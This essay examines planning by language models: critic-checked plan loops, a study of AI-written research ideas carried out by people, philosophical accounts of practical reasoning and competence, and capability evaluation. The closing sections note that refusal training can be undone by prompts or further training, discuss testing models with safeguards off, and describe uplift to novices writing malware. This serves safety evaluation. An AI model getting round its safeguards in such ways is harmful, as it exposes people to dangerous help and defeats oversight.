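SayCan estimates whether the next step is possible but doesn't check whole plans. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed a design that does. It argued that language models can't plan or check plans by themselves but are good at guessing candidate plans. The first claim no longer fits the strongest models, which now rival classical planners, but the design doesn't depend on it.

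In an LLM-Modulo system, the model proposes a complete plan and a set of critics examines it. *Hard* critics check correctness, for instance by running the plan checker VAL. *Soft* critics judge matters such as style, and may be language models themselves. If a hard critic rejects the plan, a controller collects the objections and puts them in the next prompt. In the three-block example from earlier, VAL would report the failed second step, and the model could try to repair the plan. The feedback can simply say "try again", list every error, or suggest a repair. The loop ends when all the hard critics accept a plan or the system runs out of rounds.

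If the hard critics never accept an invalid plan, the system never returns one. This property, called *soundness*, requires very strict critics. Suppose one candidate plan in ten is valid, and a critic accepts all the valid plans but also a tenth of the invalid ones. Out of 100 candidates, it accepts 10 valid plans and 9 invalid ones, so nearly half of the plans it accepts are invalid.

The system may never return a plan, because it can do so only if the model eventually guesses a valid one. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) tested this on 180 travel-planning requests. Ten rounds raised GPT-4o's success rate from 8.3% to 23.9%, leaving 137 requests without an acceptable itinerary. If each round had an independent 8.3% chance of solving each request, ten rounds would have solved about 58% of them. The much lower actual rate suggests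 that many requests were almost impossible for GPT-4o, however often it tried.

A valid plan may still not be what the user wanted. In another task used by Gundawar and colleagues, the aim was to meet as many friends as possible in a day, but the critic checked only for clashes of time and place, so a schedule with just one friend would have passed. For most of these tests, the researchers could take their critics from the benchmark's own scoring code, which a real traveller would not have.

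More recent systems have changed what the loop can do:

- In Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, up to five rounds of feedback raised DeepSeek-R1 from 43.3% to 65.5% on Blocksworld with obscured names. GPT-4o rose only from 0% to 3.8%, so a checker's objections are of little use to a model that can't produce plausible candidates.
- Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPlan*, used open-weight models, and Gemma 4 31B solved every task in four versions of Blocksworld. In one version, the goal used different words from the action descriptions. A classical planner solved none of those tasks, though it solved all the others at lower cost.
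- Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, ran the checks while the model was still reasoning. With up to four attempts, Qwen3-30B solved 97.9% of a set of maze problems, compared with 88.8% when the same checks looked only at finished answers. The system returns "No solution" if a run still breaks a rule after five corrections.

All these systems guarantee only that a plan satisfies the rules in the checker. *EvoPlan* uses a language model to translate the goal's vocabulary before checking, so a wrong translation could make the checker approve a plan for the wrong goal. Bhat and colleagues generated checks from the written policy of a simulated phone company. The policy let the agent add at most 2 GB of data to an account, but the task required exactly 2 GB. Checks based on the policy alone raised success from 32% to 42%, and adding rules learned from a few recorded runs raised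 it to 71%.

A sound plan can also fail because of the system that executes it. Nukapotula and colleagues ran ten simulated missions in which a robot had to find objects, and three failed. In all three, the plan was valid, but the robot's navigation software stopped before completing it.

*Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) aims to provide the guarantee that the loop lacks. Language models write a planning program for a whole class of tasks, along with a machine-checkable proof about the program.

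A model can catch many of its own planning mistakes without an outside checker. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro check the preconditions of each action in its plans. Its success on small Blocksworld tasks rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, which contradicts the claim that language models can't improve their plans by criticising them. But about one in ten of the final plans was still wrong, and anyone carrying one out would have had no warning.

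### Research ideas that people carried out

Most plans cannot be checked by a program like VAL. Experts can judge how promising a language model's research proposal looks, and in an earlier study they rated such proposals above those of human researchers. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether that advantage lasted once people carried out the projects.

Forty-three researchers each carried out one idea from the earlier study for a new way of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers chose preferred topics and then received an idea at random, without knowing where it came from. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper on the results. Fifty-eight experts, who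 also didn't know where the ideas came from, then wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

These are the average scores out of 10. The scores before execution come from the earlier study, where the reviewers saw only the proposals.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
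| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost more than the human ones on every measure, by between 1.0 and 1.8 points, and none of these differences is likely to be due to chance. The human ideas' overall score also fell by 0.6 points, so part of the fall in overall scores probably reflects a stricter standard for finished papers.

After execution, the human ideas were ahead on all four measures, but this lead is much less certain. It is statistically significant on three measures if every review counts separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent. When each project's reviews are averaged into one score, none of the differences is significant. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, without establishing that they were worse.

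Poorer execution doesn't seem to explain the result. Researchers spent about 19 fewer hours on the AI ideas, but reviewers rated both groups' projects as equally faithful to the original proposals and gave their code the same average score.

### Why the proposals had looked better

Before the ideas were executed, reviewers had to guess how effective they would be, and often assumed the method would work. One wrote that "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough", the project would make a solid paper. After execution, reviewers could judge effectiveness from the results. One gave a low score to an AI idea about empathetic replies because it did little better than simply prompting the model to show empathy.

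Some proposals also included work that was too expensive to do. One AI idea included a study in which native speakers of several languages would rate the outputs, and a reviewer had singled this out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who received the idea replaced the speakers with a language model, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human judgement. This happened to six AI ideas and no human ones. Leaving those six out doesn't change the main result, so unaffordable work explains only a small part of the fall.

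Readers could, in principle, have found other faults in the text of the proposals. One AI proposal planned to use a dataset that, according to the researcher who tried to use it, doesn't exist. Another named two real datasets that lacked the information its experiment needed. Reviewers of the finished projects also complained much more often than readers of the proposals about missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and heavy computing requirements. Readers of the proposals could have raised many of these points but seldom did.

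The scores before execution were also poor predictors of how individual projects scored afterwards. For the AI ideas, the correlation between scores before and after execution was −0.09 for overall score and −0.32 for excitement. For the human ideas, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.21. With only 24 AI ideas, a correlation would have to reach about 0.4 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance, so these figures don't show that exciting proposals turn out worse, but they also give no evidence that reviewers could identify the best projects in advance.

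The ideas were all about prompting, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is two years old. A newer study, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), replaced the researchers with language models that write and run the code. It used Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas for training a small model to solve mathematics problems. When Claude wrote the code, 84% of its ideas ran and produced a result, compared with only 42% when GPT-5 wrote it. GPT-5 also completed fewer of its own ideas than Claude did, so it was probably just worse at carrying out ideas here.

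In the same study, models that saw the results of earlier ideas proposed better ones. Within ten rounds, they found a training method that reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the starting method and 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On a second task, speeding up the training of a small language model, they cut the time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, while the human record was 2.1 minutes. Because these models received the results of execution, they were no longer only planning for someone else.

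### What a reader can tell from a plan

The value of a reader's verdict depends on what the reader can check the plan against. VAL checks it against an exact description of every action, so a plan it approves will work if the world and the executor behave as described. A reviewer of a research proposal has no such description, so they can find a contradiction or a missing comparison but can only predict how effective the proposal will be. A language model's ratings of ALFWorld plans were similarly poor at predicting success.

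Agreement between judges doesn't solve this. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored the same 50 research proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The best language models agreed with the experts' average about equally well. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared models with 25,139 expert ratings and found much weaker agreement. The models rated almost everything as acceptable and rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than human ones. Both studies measure whether a model shares the experts' opinion of a text, and in the ideation study that opinion didn't predict how the projects turned out.

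Researchers can tell what a plan contributes only if it is carried out under conditions that separate its effect from the executor's. Random assignment did this for the research ideas by giving human and AI proposals to similar people. SayCan comes close to the reverse comparison by testing the same planner and instructions in two kitchens, one of them harder for the robot.

A plan can have large effects even if its author never acts and the plan is bad. The 24 AI ideas took up about 2,250 hours of researchers' time, whether or not the methods worked. Kambhampati and colleagues mention travel guides produced largely by language models, which disappointed buyers who took them for usable plans. A plan can also lead people not to act, as when an engineer reads a coding agent's proposal and decides against the change. In each case the plan had an effect because a person relied on it, and people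 may rely on a plan just because it reads well.

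## Whether deliberation that is never executed is a competence

An agent can also write a plan that nobody carries out. Whether such an agent is competent depends partly on what it can do and partly on what "competent" means, which philosophers were debating long before language models existed.

Suppose five agents have all worked out that the code in auth.ts mixes up seconds and milliseconds:

- The *planner* has no tools. It reads the two files in its prompt and writes a correct repair plan, which nobody uses.
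- The *idle agent* has tools for editing files and running tests. It writes the same plan, polishes it several times and ends its turn without calling either tool.
- The *failing agent* edits the file, but the tests still fail.
- The *adviser* has no tools, but a programmer follows its plan and the tests pass.
- The *abstaining agent* has tools and finds that a colleague's repair is about to go in. A second edit would conflict with it, so the agent leaves the file alone and tells the user why.

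The planner and the adviser may be the same model writing the same text. A programmer's later actions can't change what the model was able to do, so anyone who calls only the adviser competent is describing the model and the programmer together.

### Where practical reasoning ends

Aristotle claims in *De Motu Animalium* (*On the Motion of Animals*), Chapter 7, that practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do, ends in an action. In science, someone who accepts two premises arrives at a belief, but someone who thinks that every man ought to walk, and that he is a man, walks straight away. In a longer example, a person who needs a covering works out that he needs a coat and must make one, and Aristotle says that this conclusion is also an action. He adds that the action follows only if nothing prevents it.

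Tenenbaum (2007), in *The Conclusion of Practical Reason*, is one modern defender of this view. The standard objection concerns cases where something prevents the action. Brunero, in *The Conclusion of Practical Reasoning*, describes a reader who wants more light and intends to flip the switch, but whose arm is suddenly paralysed. The reader's reasoning still seems correct and complete. John Broome, whom Brunero quotes, therefore places the conclusion one step earlier, in the intention: "Intending to act is as close to acting as reasoning alone can get us."

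Joseph Raz argues that Broome's own argument implies that practical reasoning ends one step earlier, in a belief about what one should do rather than an intention to do it. A weak-willed person can reason perfectly to the belief that they should do something and still not intend to do it. It would be odd to ask when they will finish reasoning, since they lack resolve. Brunero thinks this does not show that all practical reasoning ends in belief. Someone who intends to turn on the light and knows that flipping the switch is the only way has not finished reasoning until they intend to flip it. Brunero therefore allows practical reasoning to end in either a belief or an intention.

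Defenders of Aristotle's view would say that the planner has only done theoretical reasoning about a practical subject. Broome's view gives a less obvious answer. The paralysed reader can sincerely intend to flip the switch because they don't know they are paralysed, but a planner that knows it has no tools can hardly intend to edit the file. At most, it can form the belief that someone should edit it.

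The idle agent is harder to classify, because nothing prevents it from acting. On Raz's view, its reasoning is complete and it lacks only resolve. On Broome's view, whether its reasoning is complete depends on whether it has an intention, and a sentence such as "I will now edit auth.ts" doesn't settle that. Brunero describes an intention by its role of guiding further planning and choice and so leading to action. If the agent writes this sentence five times and an edit never becomes more likely, the sentence isn't playing that role.

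Aristotle's view accounts well for the abstaining agent. In his second example, someone who thinks that no man should walk, and that he is a man, stays where he is. Leaving the file alone can therefore be the proper conclusion of practical reasoning, although a reader couldn't tell the abstaining agent from the idle one by looking only at the file.

The dispute is about where reasoning properly stops. Even if the paralysed reader has reasoned perfectly, they still can't turn on the light, so none of this settles who is competent.

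### Ryle's chess player

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) attacked the idea that doing something intelligently means first considering a rule and then acting on it. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and maxim of the game. The opponent can recite them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Knowing how to play is therefore different from knowing that the maxims are true, and a player shows that he knows how by playing.

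Ryle's main argument is a regress:

1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the agent has first intelligently considered a rule for it.
2. Considering a rule is itself something that an agent can do well or badly, for instance by picking a relevant or an irrelevant one.
3. The agent must then first have considered a rule for considering rules, and another rule before that.

Ryle argues that if every intelligent act required an earlier intelligent act of thought, no intelligent act could ever begin. He concludes that some intelligence must be in the act itself, without an earlier act of thought.

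Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, a person knows how to swim if they know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for them to swim. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains, they answer that the regress arises only if people consider rules on purpose, since only then would considering a rule require know-how of its own. But a driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red without deciding to think about it. The dispute continues, and defenders of Ryle have since recast the argument in terms of what people do intelligently, whether or not on purpose, because a person can bring the right or wrong rule to mind without meaning to.

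Part of Ryle's conclusion holds for a ReAct agent whichever side is right. The agent writes a thought before acting, but it doesn't write another thought before that one. At some point the network has to produce a sensible next word without first writing about it, so the agent's skill can't lie entirely in its written deliberation. The writing can still be useful, even to a skilled agent. Kimi K3, which is far from a novice at repairing software, fixed many fewer bugs when researchers deleted its reasoning. This counts against Ryle's view that rules and maxims help only the half-trained.

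Stanley and Williamson also have to explain why the chess player's knowledge isn't enough. Suppose an instructor points at a swimmer and says, "That is a way you could swim too". The pupil now knows a true proposition about how to swim, but still can't swim. Defenders of their view answer that to know how to swim, the pupil must know the proposition in a special, practical way. Critics find this obscure, but one proposal makes it fairly concrete by comparing such knowledge to a computer program, which breaks a task into operations that the system can perform. On this proposal, the same plan can be know-how for a programmer but not for a program that applies only exact edits.

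Someone may also know how to do something without being able to do it. Stanley and Williamson give the example of a ski instructor who knows how to perform a stunt that she can't do herself. If they are right, the planner could know how to repair auth.ts without being able to repair it. Other philosophers argue that knowing how to do something always requires the ability to do it.

Ryle's view is more favourable to the planner than his emphasis on deeds suggests. He counts thinking as something people do, and do well or badly, so a good plan displays skill at planning. He also holds that people can know how to advise without knowing how to behave, and the reverse, since advising takes extra skills such as putting the matter into words. Ryle says that someone who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but can't use it to work out another distance has museum-possession of the fact, not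 workshop-possession. The planner applied its knowledge of time units to a new problem, so it has workshop-possession of that knowledge, even though it used it only to plan.

### What can hide a competence

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge that underlies an ability, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. A tired speaker may produce a garbled sentence and still know the language. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that comparisons between people and machines had neglected this distinction, and that a machine with the relevant competence may still fail a test because of a superficial constraint on its performance.

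Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction without mentioning knowledge. *Performance* is how well a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and *competence* is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of panic. They think researchers apply the distinction almost entirely to language models' successes, doubting that a success shows competence but accepting a failure as evidence that competence is missing.

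They describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide a language model's competence:

- *The test may demand something extra.* A model can fail to report which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is better English, while giving the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The question tests whether it can make a judgement about grammar, which is a separate skill from following the grammar.
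- *The model may have too little computation.* One experimental model works on a problem by passing it repeatedly through the same layers. It gave the wrong answer to a question about glow sticks and jars after a few passes, and the right one after more.
- *Another process in the network may interfere.* A small network trained to do modular addition had already formed a general method for it, but answers that it had memorised earlier kept spoiling the results until further training removed them.

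The agent may be idle because the format for tool calls is unfamiliar, because it has too few tokens left, or because training gave it a habit of stopping to ask permission.

Whether a failure shows a lack of competence or only an obstacle to showing it depends on which competence is being assessed. A model that finds a bug but garbles the command for editing the file is still competent at diagnosis, which does not depend on the command format. Repairing software on a computer does require issuing correct commands, so the same error counts against the model's competence at repair. Defining the competence narrowly enough could explain away any failure.

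A model can also succeed without being competent. According to Millière and Rathkopf, a model that answers sums from a giant table of memorised ones isn't competent at addition, because it couldn't answer a sum that isn't in the table. A model with a general method is competent, even if people use a different method. The planner's repair is therefore better evidence of competence if the bug is new than if the bug and its fix were in the training data.

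### An ability that never shows

The phrase "under ideal conditions" is open to the objection that a defender can blame any failure by the agent on one more obstacle. If no possible result could refute a claim, we learn nothing about the agent from it.

The reply is that blaming a particular obstacle is a prediction. If the format for tool calls is what stops the idle agent, it should start editing when it gets a simpler format. If it doesn't, and changing the prompt and raising the token limit don't help either, the claim of hidden competence gets weaker each time. Failures also limit how large a hidden success rate can be. If the true success rate is $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of failing $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when

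$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies this limit to 128 failed attempts, which gives a success rate of at most about 2.3%. A higher rate is still possible, but it would make that many failures in a row very unlikely. The limit applies only to the conditions of the test. Nobody has given the planner tools, so it has made no attempts ($n = 0$), and its record of repairs is compatible with any success rate.

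An ability that has never been shown is different from one that could never be shown. We can know that a wine glass is fragile without dropping it, because similar glasses have broken. Philosophers call fragility a *disposition*, a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, and many think of abilities in a similar way. Something can also block a disposition without removing it, as packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking. For the planner, evidence of the ability might come from repairs the same model made in other projects, where it had tools.

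But the objection is right that if the planner would not repair a file under any conditions, saying it has the ability to repair one adds nothing to our knowledge that it writes good plans.

A fair test also limits how much help the evaluator can give. If the evaluator pastes the exact edit into the prompt and the model copies it into a command, the test shows only that the model can copy text.

### What trying means for a system that writes

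Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, combine these ideas in a single test. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to try. More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions $B$, such as a prompt and a way of choosing the next token, in which

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{the model tries},\, B)$$

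is high across a suitable range of tasks. They require reliability because even a program that picks tokens at random could occasionally write a correct answer.

A model "tries" to do something if that aim best explains its output. An evaluator can check this by changing the input, without assuming that the model has a will. Suppose a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model replies 57. The answer is correct, but if the user changes 23 to 24, the model will still reply 57, so it wasn't trying to add. A model that is trying to add should change its answer when the numbers change, but not when only the wording changes.

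The same check works for plans. The planner's plan should change if the evaluator moves the bug to another function, but not if the evaluator only renames the user. The check also works for the failing agent. If the agent makes the same stock edit whatever the bug is, it wasn't trying to repair this one, and its failure is weak evidence about whether it could.

A text-only model can try to do only what can be done by producing text. According to Harding and Sharadin, if no string of text would count as performing an action, the model can't perform it. The planner can therefore try to write a repair plan but can't try to edit auth.ts. If a developer adds a program that carries out commands, a string that previously only described an edit becomes an edit. The network is the same in both cases, so whether its output is deliberation or an attempt depends on the program that receives it.

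The question "can the planner repair auth.ts?" therefore has two readings. Harding and Sharadin usually identify the model with the network alone and treat the surrounding software as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone is judging antique vases. On that reading, the planner may well be able to repair the file, and giving it tools would test this. If "the planner" means the product as the user has it, without tools, the answer is no. Harding and Sharadin also suggest treating very complex surrounding software as making a new model, and some of the systems for controlling plans described earlier might be complex enough to count.

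The two readings resemble a distinction between general and specific ability. A person who can break vases in general can't break one while it is wrapped in thick bubble wrap. Harding and Sharadin argue that a model behind a perfect content filter similarly keeps its general ability to produce harmful text, though the model and filter together lack the specific ability.

The idle agent shows a weakness of any test that depends on trying. Suppose an evaluator runs it 1,000 times. It makes an edit in 20 of those runs and the tests pass in 18. It has succeeded in 90% of its attempts, so by the conditional test it may well be able to repair the file. But a user who relies on it gets a repaired file 1.8% of the time, because what the user gets is

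$$P(\text{tries} \mid B_0) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{tries},\, B_0)$$

where $B_0$ is the conditions in which they actually use it. The 20 attempts may also have been unusually easy cases. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge both points. They recommend caution when a model tries only rarely, and say that evaluators should sometimes report how often it tries as well.

If the agent never tries, there are no attempts to judge. Philosophers have discussed a similar problem in people. Someone may be able to dance well but get so nervous when they try that they can only flail about. Harding and Sharadin can amend their test to require that some action the model is likely to take would lead to success. Under that test, an agent that would never call the editing tool, whatever the prompt, doesn't count as able to repair the file.

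They also suggest that examples in the prompt make a model more likely to try, whereas chain of thought makes it more likely to succeed once it does. This distinction is less clear in agents. The agent that reasoned that a document was unreachable never ran the search, so its reasoning stopped it from trying.

### How the accounts judge the five agents

The table applies four of these accounts to the five agents. The last two columns are about the ability to repair the file, except for the abstaining agent, where they are about the ability to decide when to edit.

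| | Has it finished its practical reasoning? | What skill has it shown? (Ryle) | Could an obstacle be hiding competence? (Millière and Rathkopf) | Would it succeed if it tried? (Harding and Sharadin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Only if a belief is enough | Planning | Yes, it has no tools | Unknown until it has tools |
| Idle agent | Only if a belief is enough, or if it has an intention | Planning | Yes, and the evaluator has to find it | Unknown, for lack of attempts |
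| Failing agent | Yes | Diagnosis, but not repair | Yes, if something outside the skill caused the failure | Not this time; more attempts would show how often |
| Adviser | Only if a belief is enough | Planning and advising | Yes, it has no tools | Unknown for the model; the programmer succeeded with its help |
| Abstaining agent | Yes, by leaving the file alone | Judgement, if it does edit when it should | There is no failure to explain | Yes, if its choice changes with the reasons |

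All four accounts can treat good deliberation as an achievement. Even defenders of Aristotle's view deny only that the planner's reasoning was practical, not that it was good. The accounts differ on what the plan shows about the planner's skill at repair. For Ryle, a person shows that skill by repairing things, and the planner hasn't done that. Millière and Rathkopf leave open whether the planner has the competence and ask for evidence. Harding and Sharadin say what evidence would settle the matter, once someone has decided whether the tools belong to the system. These positions are largely compatible, since Ryle is describing how people show a skill, while the others ask what a system could do in conditions that haven't occurred.

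A failed repair alone gives little information about which ability an agent lacks. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) gives the example of an agent that can't find a reward hidden in a simulated room. The agent may not represent that hidden objects still exist, it may have forgotten where the object was, or it may be bad at finding its way. To distinguish these explanations, the paper compares results across many tasks that need these abilities in different combinations. Similarly, if an agent that fails to repair auth.ts can edit files correctly in other projects, its trouble probably isn't with editing.

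An evaluator can distinguish the idle agent from the abstaining one by pairing tasks that call for action, such as editing a file, with tasks where the file should be left alone. The idle agent would fail every task of the first kind, but it would get a perfect score on a test made up only of the second. The systems in the October 2026 study had the opposite bias, towards acting, and rarely recognised a task as impossible.

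### Three claims about an agent

People who call an agent competent may mean that it produces valid plans, that it carries out plans it is given, or that it gets things done. Each of these claims needs its own test.

High scores on the first two don't guarantee the third. Let $v$ be the chance that the agent's plan is valid, $u$ the chance that it follows its plan, $e$ the chance that it succeeds when it follows a valid plan, and $r$ its chance of success otherwise. If it is equally likely to follow good and bad plans, its overall chance of success is

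$$S = v u e + (1 - v u)\, r$$

These are three invented agents.

| | Valid plan, $v$ | Follows it, $u$ | Succeeds with a valid plan, $e$ | Succeeds otherwise, $r$ | Gets things done, $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely acts on its plans | 90% | 20% | 90% | 5% | 20% |
| Writes very long plans | 90% | 100% | 36% | 5% | 33% |
| Plans badly but tests and retries | 10% | 100% | 90% | 92% | 92% |

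The first agent is a milder case of the idle agent. It writes valid plans 90% of the time and could carry them out 90% of the time, but it acts on only 20% of its plans.

The second agent could also score 90% on a test of carrying out plans. If it gets each step right 98% of the time and the test uses plans with five steps, it will complete about 90% of them ($0.98^5$). But if its own plans have 50 steps, it will complete only about 36% ($0.98^{50}$). The evaluator has measured its execution on plans that are much shorter than the ones it writes.

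If neither of these problems arises, the two scores set a minimum for the agent's success rate. An agent that always follows its plans, and whose plans are no harder to carry out than those in the test, fails at most 10% of the time because of a bad plan and at most another 10% because of bad execution, so it succeeds at least 80% of the time.

The third agent rarely has a correct plan before it starts. Each edit has a 40% chance of working, but the agent runs the tests after every edit and gets five attempts, so it succeeds $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92%, of the time. Other agents may succeed without a correct written plan because they plan inside the network or have memorised the fix. A high $S$ is a good reason to call an agent competent at tasks like the ones in the test, but how well it does on other tasks depends on how it succeeds. The agent that relies on retries will do much worse when there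 are no tests to run or when a mistake can't be undone.

Supplying a correct plan, as *SciTaRC* did, can show whether an agent's own plans were limiting its success. If success doesn't rise, the agent may be carrying out the supplied plan badly or ignoring it. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, also gives the model wrong answers to the steps before the one being tested, which helps distinguish these two cases. An agent that uses its plan should do worse with a deliberately wrong one, unless it notices the mistake.

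### Judging usefulness and danger from a plan

A written plan supports some conclusions even if it is never executed. If a sound checker has accepted the plan, it will work for any executor that performs its actions in a world that fits the description. If a system writes valid plans for many new and varied tasks, it is competent at planning for tasks of that kind. If a plan contains a fact that wasn't in the prompt, such as the location of a software vulnerability, anyone who reads the plan now has that fact.

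A system that writes a plan may not be able to carry it out. Testing whether it can requires letting it act, preferably with the tools and kinds of tasks it will encounter in use. Failing to write a good plan is also weak evidence that a system can't do a task, because it may still succeed by trying things and checking the results.

How reliable an ability must be before it matters depends on whether the ability is useful or harmful. A company that wants auth.ts repaired needs an agent that succeeds nearly every time. As Harding and Sharadin note, a harmful ability may be a concern if the model shows it in any situation. A model that has failed 128 times out of 128 could still have a true success rate of 2.3%. It would then have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, so the failures are reassuring only if an attacker can't easily keep trying.

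A planner without tools can still be dangerous, because people who have tools can carry out its plans. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what its users can do with it. A model that can't create malware by itself might still enable an inexperienced programmer to create some. To measure this, researchers have to compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. If 10% of novices succeed alone and 30% succeed with the plan, the plan raises the success rate by 20 percentage points, which researchers couldn't determine just by reading it. The effect would be different for experts, who may have little use for the plan.

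Refusal is also poor evidence of inability. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model to decline harmful requests mostly changes how often it tries, not whether it would succeed if it tried. Prompts that get around the training, or a little further training, can often bring the behaviour back, so evaluators have reason to test models with some safeguards off, as AISI has done. These tests measure what the model can do in general, but the risk from the product as sold also depends on its filters and how easily someone can remove them.

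When an agent does not take a harmful action in a test, it may have judged the action wrong, been idle, or been unable to do it. An agent that was unable may take the action if given better tools, and one that was idle may take it after a small change to the prompt. An agent that judged the action wrong should still decline after both changes, but act when the evaluator removes whatever made the action harmful.
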